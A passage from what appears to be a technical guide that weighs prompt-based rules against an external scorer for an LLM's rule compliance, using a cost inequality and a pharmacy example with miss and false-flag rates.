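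| External scorer alone | The model follows written rules poorly, and a program or a validated reward model covers the whole specification |
| Both | The prompt helps but leaves too many violations, and the scorer catches enough of them |

Whether the scorer catches enough depends on its mistakes as well. Let $v$ be the violation rate with the prompt alone, $m$ the share of violations that the scorer misses and $a$ the share of compliant responses that it wrongly flags. If the system replaces every flagged response with a refusal, adding the scorer is worthwhile when

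$$v(1-m)\,C_{\text{violation}}>(1-v)\,a\,C_{\text{refusal}},$$

where $C_{\text{violation}}$ and $C_{\text{refusal}}$ are the costs of a violation and a needless refusal. Computing costs would come on top.

Suppose the scorer misses 30% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant responses. If the model breaks the rules 16% of the time, the scorer stops about 11 violations per 100 responses and blocks about four compliant ones. If the model breaks them only 2% of the time, the scorer stops 1.4 violations and blocks 4.9 compliant responses, so it is worth using only if a violation is at least 3.5 times as harmful as a needless refusal. A wrong dose is easily that harmful, but a slip in tone probably isn't. False alarms do less harm with best-of-N because the decoder can return another compliant response instead of a refusal.

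The pharmacy should measure $m$ on responses that the model wrote with the rules in its prompt. Including the rules will have prevented most obvious violations, so a scorer that catches 90% of violations in responses written without them may catch a much smaller share of those that remain.
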